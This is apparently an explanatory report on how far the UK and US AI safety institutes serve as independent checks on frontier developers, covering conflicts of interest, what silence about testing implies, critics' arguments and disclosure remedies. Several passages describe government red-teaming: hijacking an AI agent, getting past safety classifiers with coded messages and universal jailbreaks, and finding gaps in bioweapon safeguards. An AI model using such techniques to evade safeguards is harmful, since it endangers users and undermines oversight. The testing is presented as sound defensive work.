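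In September 2025 ACOBA told Sunak not to use privileged information in his job at Anthropic. It also told him not to lobby the British government for the company, or advise the company on government contracts, for two years after leaving office. He had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics. The two years ended in July 2026, but a separate ban on paid lobbying still applied to him as an MP. ACOBA found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job. Sunak said he had held no one-to-one meetings with Anthropic as Prime Minister and would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded.

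Clifford's appointment caused more trouble because he initially remained chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research with public money. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Anthropic said that, under an arrangement with the government, he would stay out of any ARIA business involving the company. He had resigned from ARIA by 7 September. That day, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked ministers to publish the safeguards and their assessment of the conflict.

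No public evidence links either appointment to the silence about refused access. The government was already refusing to discuss access in April 2024, well over a year before Sunak took his job. Narayan's refusal to answer in January 2026 covered OpenAI, xAI and Meta as well as Anthropic, and AISI's August findings were worse for Anthropic's model than for OpenAI's. The hope of a future job could still make an official more cautious, but the published records would not show that.

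## What silence proves and whether the institutes are an independent check

If neither AISI nor CAISI mentions a newly released model, that is usually weak evidence that the developer withheld the model from them, because both institutes test models without announcing it. Whether they are an independent check depends on what they are checking. AISI has a good record of finding dangers in models, but it rarely shows the public whether a developer kept its testing pledge.

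### What an outsider can infer from silence

Bayes' rule is a method for working out how far new evidence should change a belief. It combines how common each explanation is with how often that explanation would produce the evidence. Here, the evidence is that an institute has announced no test of a new model. Either no test took place, or the institute tested the model and kept quiet.

Suppose developers release 100 models and the institute tests 80 of them before launch. (The numbers are illustrative, as outsiders don't know the real ones.) If the institute announces half of its tests, 60 models go unannounced: 40 that were tested and 20 that weren't. Anyone who assumed that an unannounced model was untested would therefore be wrong two times out of three.

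If the institute announces 95% of its tests, only four tested models go unannounced. The chance that an unannounced model is untested is then 20 in 24, or 83%. If it announces none, the chance stays at 20%, and outsiders learn nothing from the silence. In general, where u is the share of releases that go untested and a is the share of tests that the institute announces:

P(untested, given no announcement) = u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − a))

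A model may go untested because the institute never asked for it or received it late, rather than because the developer refused access. Suppose an institute tests 80 of 100 models, and developers refused access to five of the other 20. If the institute announces half of its tests, 60 models go unannounced, and the chance that any one of them was refused is 5 in 60, or 8%. If it announces 95% of its tests, the chance rises only to 21%. To reveal refusals, the institute would also have to publish which models it had asked for.

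AISI seems to announce only a small share of its tests, and that share seems to vary by developer. The titles and summaries on its blog name several Anthropic and OpenAI models but none of Google's, although AISI has tested some of them. Its silence about a new Gemini model is therefore almost no evidence that Google withheld the model, though silence about a new Claude model is slightly better evidence that Anthropic did.

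After the report that AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, The Next Web suggested that if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release, the company had probably made a one-off decision rather than adopted a policy. The launch of that next model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not settle the question, because whether AISI had access to it is not public. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, noted that Narayan did not list all the models involved when he spoke about testing in October.

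### When silence would give a developer away

Economists have studied when people should treat silence as bad news. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller with favorable information about its product will disclose it if disclosure is free and buyers can verify it, which puts pressure on other sellers to disclose too.

Imagine three developers with similar models. AISI tested one model for six weeks, another for one week and the third not at all. Customers don't know which is which, but each developer can prove its own record. The developer with six weeks of testing discloses it. Customers now assume that the others had one week or none, so the developer with one week discloses too, to avoid being mistaken for the one with none. Customers can then tell that the developer still silent has the untested model. Economists call this unravelling.

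Unravelling works only if customers expect companies to disclose and know that disclosure is easy. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that it can stop when outsiders are unsure whether a silent company has any information to disclose, because a company with bad news can then pass for one with nothing to disclose. Customers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people did not draw sufficiently negative conclusions when others withheld information.

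AISI's silence is informative only if it can easily disclose its tests, and confidentiality can prevent that. If an agreement or a minister's policy bars AISI from mentioning a test, it will be silent about good results as well as about models it could not test. This seems to have happened with AISI's reported test of Google's Gemini Ultra, a good result that the government has not published.

Developers can disclose whether a model was tested more easily than AISI can. OpenAI and Anthropic have both mentioned AISI's tests in launch documents, apparently without harm. If most system cards included a line on government testing, a card without one would stand out.

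### Four parts of independence

To be an independent check, an institute needs the power to obtain a model, the freedom to choose its own tests, the freedom to publish what it finds, and funding that the developer cannot withdraw. The scores below are judgements based on the public record, which has less information about CAISI.

| Part of independence | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to obtain the model | None | None of its own, but its government has leverage |
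| Freedom to choose tests | High, within the access it receives | Moderate, with much of the work classified |
| Freedom to publish | Moderate | Low |
| Funding free of the developer | High | High, but the budget is small |

Neither institute can require a developer to give it access to a model. In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation also "does not guarantee" that companies will disclose incidents, or act when AISI considers a model less safe than they do. CAISI has an advantage in practice because it is part of the government that imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

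AISI does well on choosing tests because it decides which models to ask for and designs many of its own tests, including a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. According to The Next Web, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. But AISI can run only the tests that its access and time allow. Charnock and colleagues add that testers need continuing access to the same version of a model so that others can repeat their work and the developer cannot pick out its best results.

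There is less evidence about CAISI's choices. In 2025 it attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, by combining ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. This suggests CAISI was free to devise its own approach. Some of its other work takes place in classified settings, where outsiders cannot see who sets the questions.

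AISI's freedom to publish is harder to judge. Its August 2026 report on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol embarrassed two important partners, so AISI can publish unwelcome results. But it sits in the Cabinet Office, and it published its letter about the growing risks of AI at Andy Burnham's request. The Prime Minister's Office said the letter had briefed him, so he may have had good reason to see it first. The request still shows that publishing such advice can depend on a prime minister's wishes. CAISI gets a lower score because it has published little about American models since 2024 and has left OpenAI and Anthropic to describe some of its findings.

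Taxpayers mainly fund both institutes, while Google paid the private groups that tested Gemini 2.5. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That implies about $80 million for AISI. Developers cannot cut off this money, but only they can give AISI early access to their models.

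Public money may not be enough if the institutes' work grows. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested fees or levies on industry. A compulsory levy would compromise an institute less than voluntary payments, because a developer could not stop paying after a bad result.

### Checking a model and checking a promise

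An institute needs skilled testers, deep access and time to check whether a model is safe. Checking whether a developer kept its pledge mostly takes records of when the institute asked for the model, when it received it, what kind of access it got, and when the developer released the model. AISI must already have much of this information in its correspondence.

The second job does need some technical work, because the developer could supply one version and release another. The Ada Lovelace Institute called this a "bait-and-switch" and warned that small changes to a product can override its safety features. An institute would have to compare the version it tested with the one released. The two might differ for an innocent reason, such as the developer fixing a flaw the testers found.

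Hurel and colleagues describe three functions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has identified for outside testing: confirming that a developer's own tests are sound, checking its safety claims by independent methods, and adding to its staff's skills and capacity. The list does not include checking whether the developer kept its promises to governments.

The two jobs also conflict, because doing the second could lose AISI the goodwill it needs for the first. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposal would separate them by creating a new regulator with legal powers, while AISI supplies technical evidence, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI's scientists could then keep working with a company while the regulator dealt with its broken promises. The separation could not be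 complete, because the regulator would still need AISI's records of its requests.

### How well the critics' claims hold up

In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute made the best-developed case against voluntary testing, under the heading "Testing without teeth". It compared AISI to a drugs regulator that lets the manufacturer set the standards and cannot refuse approval. It argued that testing is "meaningless" without the power to block a dangerous release.

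CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, in some conditions, have let an attacker remotely control a user's session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, without any legal order. But a one-day fix costs a company very little. A harder test would be a finding that required a developer to delay or cancel a profitable launch, and no public case appears to show AISI or CAISI achieving that.

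At the committee's October 2026 hearing, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company could pause a model's training or deployment, or decide not to release it, after a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if one of these bodies presented convincing evidence of danger. Both added that their companies do not always control models that other companies host, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish news report. These are further voluntary promises, and Anthropic would presumably decide for itself what evidence is convincing.

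The Ada Lovelace Institute had weaker evidence for its claim that three of the four main developers had failed to provide "requested" access, because the press reports it relied on did not establish that AISI had made those requests. Its complaint about a lack of powers has held up better. When Narayan promised more protection from AI threats in October 2026, the institute's Nuala Polo said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

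The institute criticizes AISI's powers more than its competence. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute recently praised AISI's "world-leading work".

Ed Newton-Rex makes the same point more bluntly, saying that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth". The Mythos 5.1 case supports him, because AISI could not insist on access. But only days earlier it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so it evidently gets access to some important models without compulsion. The mandatory testing he wants would strengthen AISI's position with developers, but it could not guarantee access if the US government told them to refuse.

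Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute doubts that AISI can keep its position. He wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on it beyond the next two years "is unserious". According to The Next Web's account of his argument, the US government could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The White House's reported reversal in October shows that the decline is not inevitable, but it is too recent to show that McBride is wrong.

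### The case for private testing

AISI's defenders can point to private findings that led to fixes, such as the gaps in GPT-5's protection against biological weapons that OpenAI closed before release. For that work, according to Whittaker, AISI had versions of the model without the usual refusals and could see the reasoning of the model's safety monitor. AISI and CAISI also attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers and got past them with coded messages and universal jailbreaks, which work across many subjects. Anthropic then changed the classifiers' design.

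This is good evidence that private cooperation makes models safer. Testers had the deep access they needed, and publishing the flaws before the companies fixed them would have helped attackers. However, the accounts come from the institutes and the companies, which all want the partnership to look successful. The fixes also have limits. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology acknowledged in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that people could still get around the safeguards of every system AISI had tested.

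Miles Brundage's view is that safety suffers if AISI, the stronger tester, loses access. The two institutes' budgets support this view, but budget is a rough measure because CAISI can bring in experts from other agencies and may have access to intelligence that AISI lacks. A stronger reason to think lost access harms safety is that the institutes find different flaws. In their 2025 work with OpenAI, CAISI found ways to hijack an agent, while AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards against biological weapons. If either team had lacked access, some of those flaws would probably have gone unfixed for longer.

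All of this is consistent with the critics' complaint about power, because AISI can run valuable tests on the models it receives and still have no recourse when a developer withholds one.

### Four ways to end the guessing

Governments and developers could tell the public more without publishing test results. Each option below would deal with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it reveals | Main risk | Who could introduce it |
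|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no register after each release | Whether the institute had asked for the model and had it before launch | Developers cooperate less, or give token access to earn a "yes" | The institutes, with political approval; Parliament or Congress by law |
| Delayed disclosure | The same facts, some months later | Customers learn too late to use the information | The institutes, by policy or in agreements with developers |
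| Confidential reports to a parliamentary committee | The full story to MPs, but little to the public | MPs learn of a refusal and cannot discuss it | AISI and a committee by agreement; Parliament by law |
| Disclosure by developers | Who tested the model, when and with what access | Companies describe the testing vaguely or flatteringly | Developers at once; lawmakers if they refuse |

A register would work best if it covered every model above a published threshold. AISI would then record cooperative and uncooperative developers in the same way, so officials would not have to accuse anybody. The science committee's chair wanted a list of offenders in 2024, but officials would have to decide to blame each company on it, which is difficult when nobody knows whether the company or the White House was responsible for the lack of access.

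With a register, the public would have learned soon after March 2025 that AISI did not have access to Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, about five months before Google disclosed it. The entry for Mythos 5.1 would have been "no", with no reason given. AISI could also list how many working days of access it had before release, to discourage developers from granting only token access. The remaining risk is that a developer who dislikes its entry withdraws, and nobody has tested how likely that is.

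Delaying publication would address the security concern about revealing which models British officials currently understand well, but it would make the record less useful to customers. Anthropic released three Mythos models within five months, so with a six-month delay, customers would have got the record on the first model only after two successors were out. The delay matters less for checking pledges, since a developer's conduct over several years is still informative. A 30-day delay would protect most launch secrets and be more useful to customers.

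A committee could hear about matters too sensitive for a register, such as a request from an allied government. MPs would need to agree on secrecy in advance, because committees often publish their correspondence. Chi Onwurah, for example, told Narayan in her September letter that she intended to publish both the letter and his reply. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's spy agencies, already handles secret material, but it might need a wider remit to cover AISI. Whichever committee took this on could publish totals, for example that AISI had asked for 20 models and received 17 in time, so that outsiders would at least know how common missing access is.

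The easiest remedy is for developers to add a line to each system card naming the government institutes that had access to the model, with the dates and type of access, or stating that none did. The developers that signed the Seoul commitments have already promised to explain how governments take part in their assessments, and this line would put that promise into practice. The dates matter because a developer can describe late checks favourably, as Google did with AISI's checks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Institutes would also need permission to correct misleading accounts.

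Burnham could ask for this. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to sign a "Manchester Compact" under which developers are open about risks and independent experts can check how they manage them. AISI is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and could include a standard line on government testing in them without waiting for a new law.

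MPs are also pressing for legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a statutory body that could test systems before they go on the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. The government has not committed to either. In his September letter to Liam Byrne, Narayan said only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". As the lawyers summarise them, neither proposal includes a duty to publish which developers refused access.
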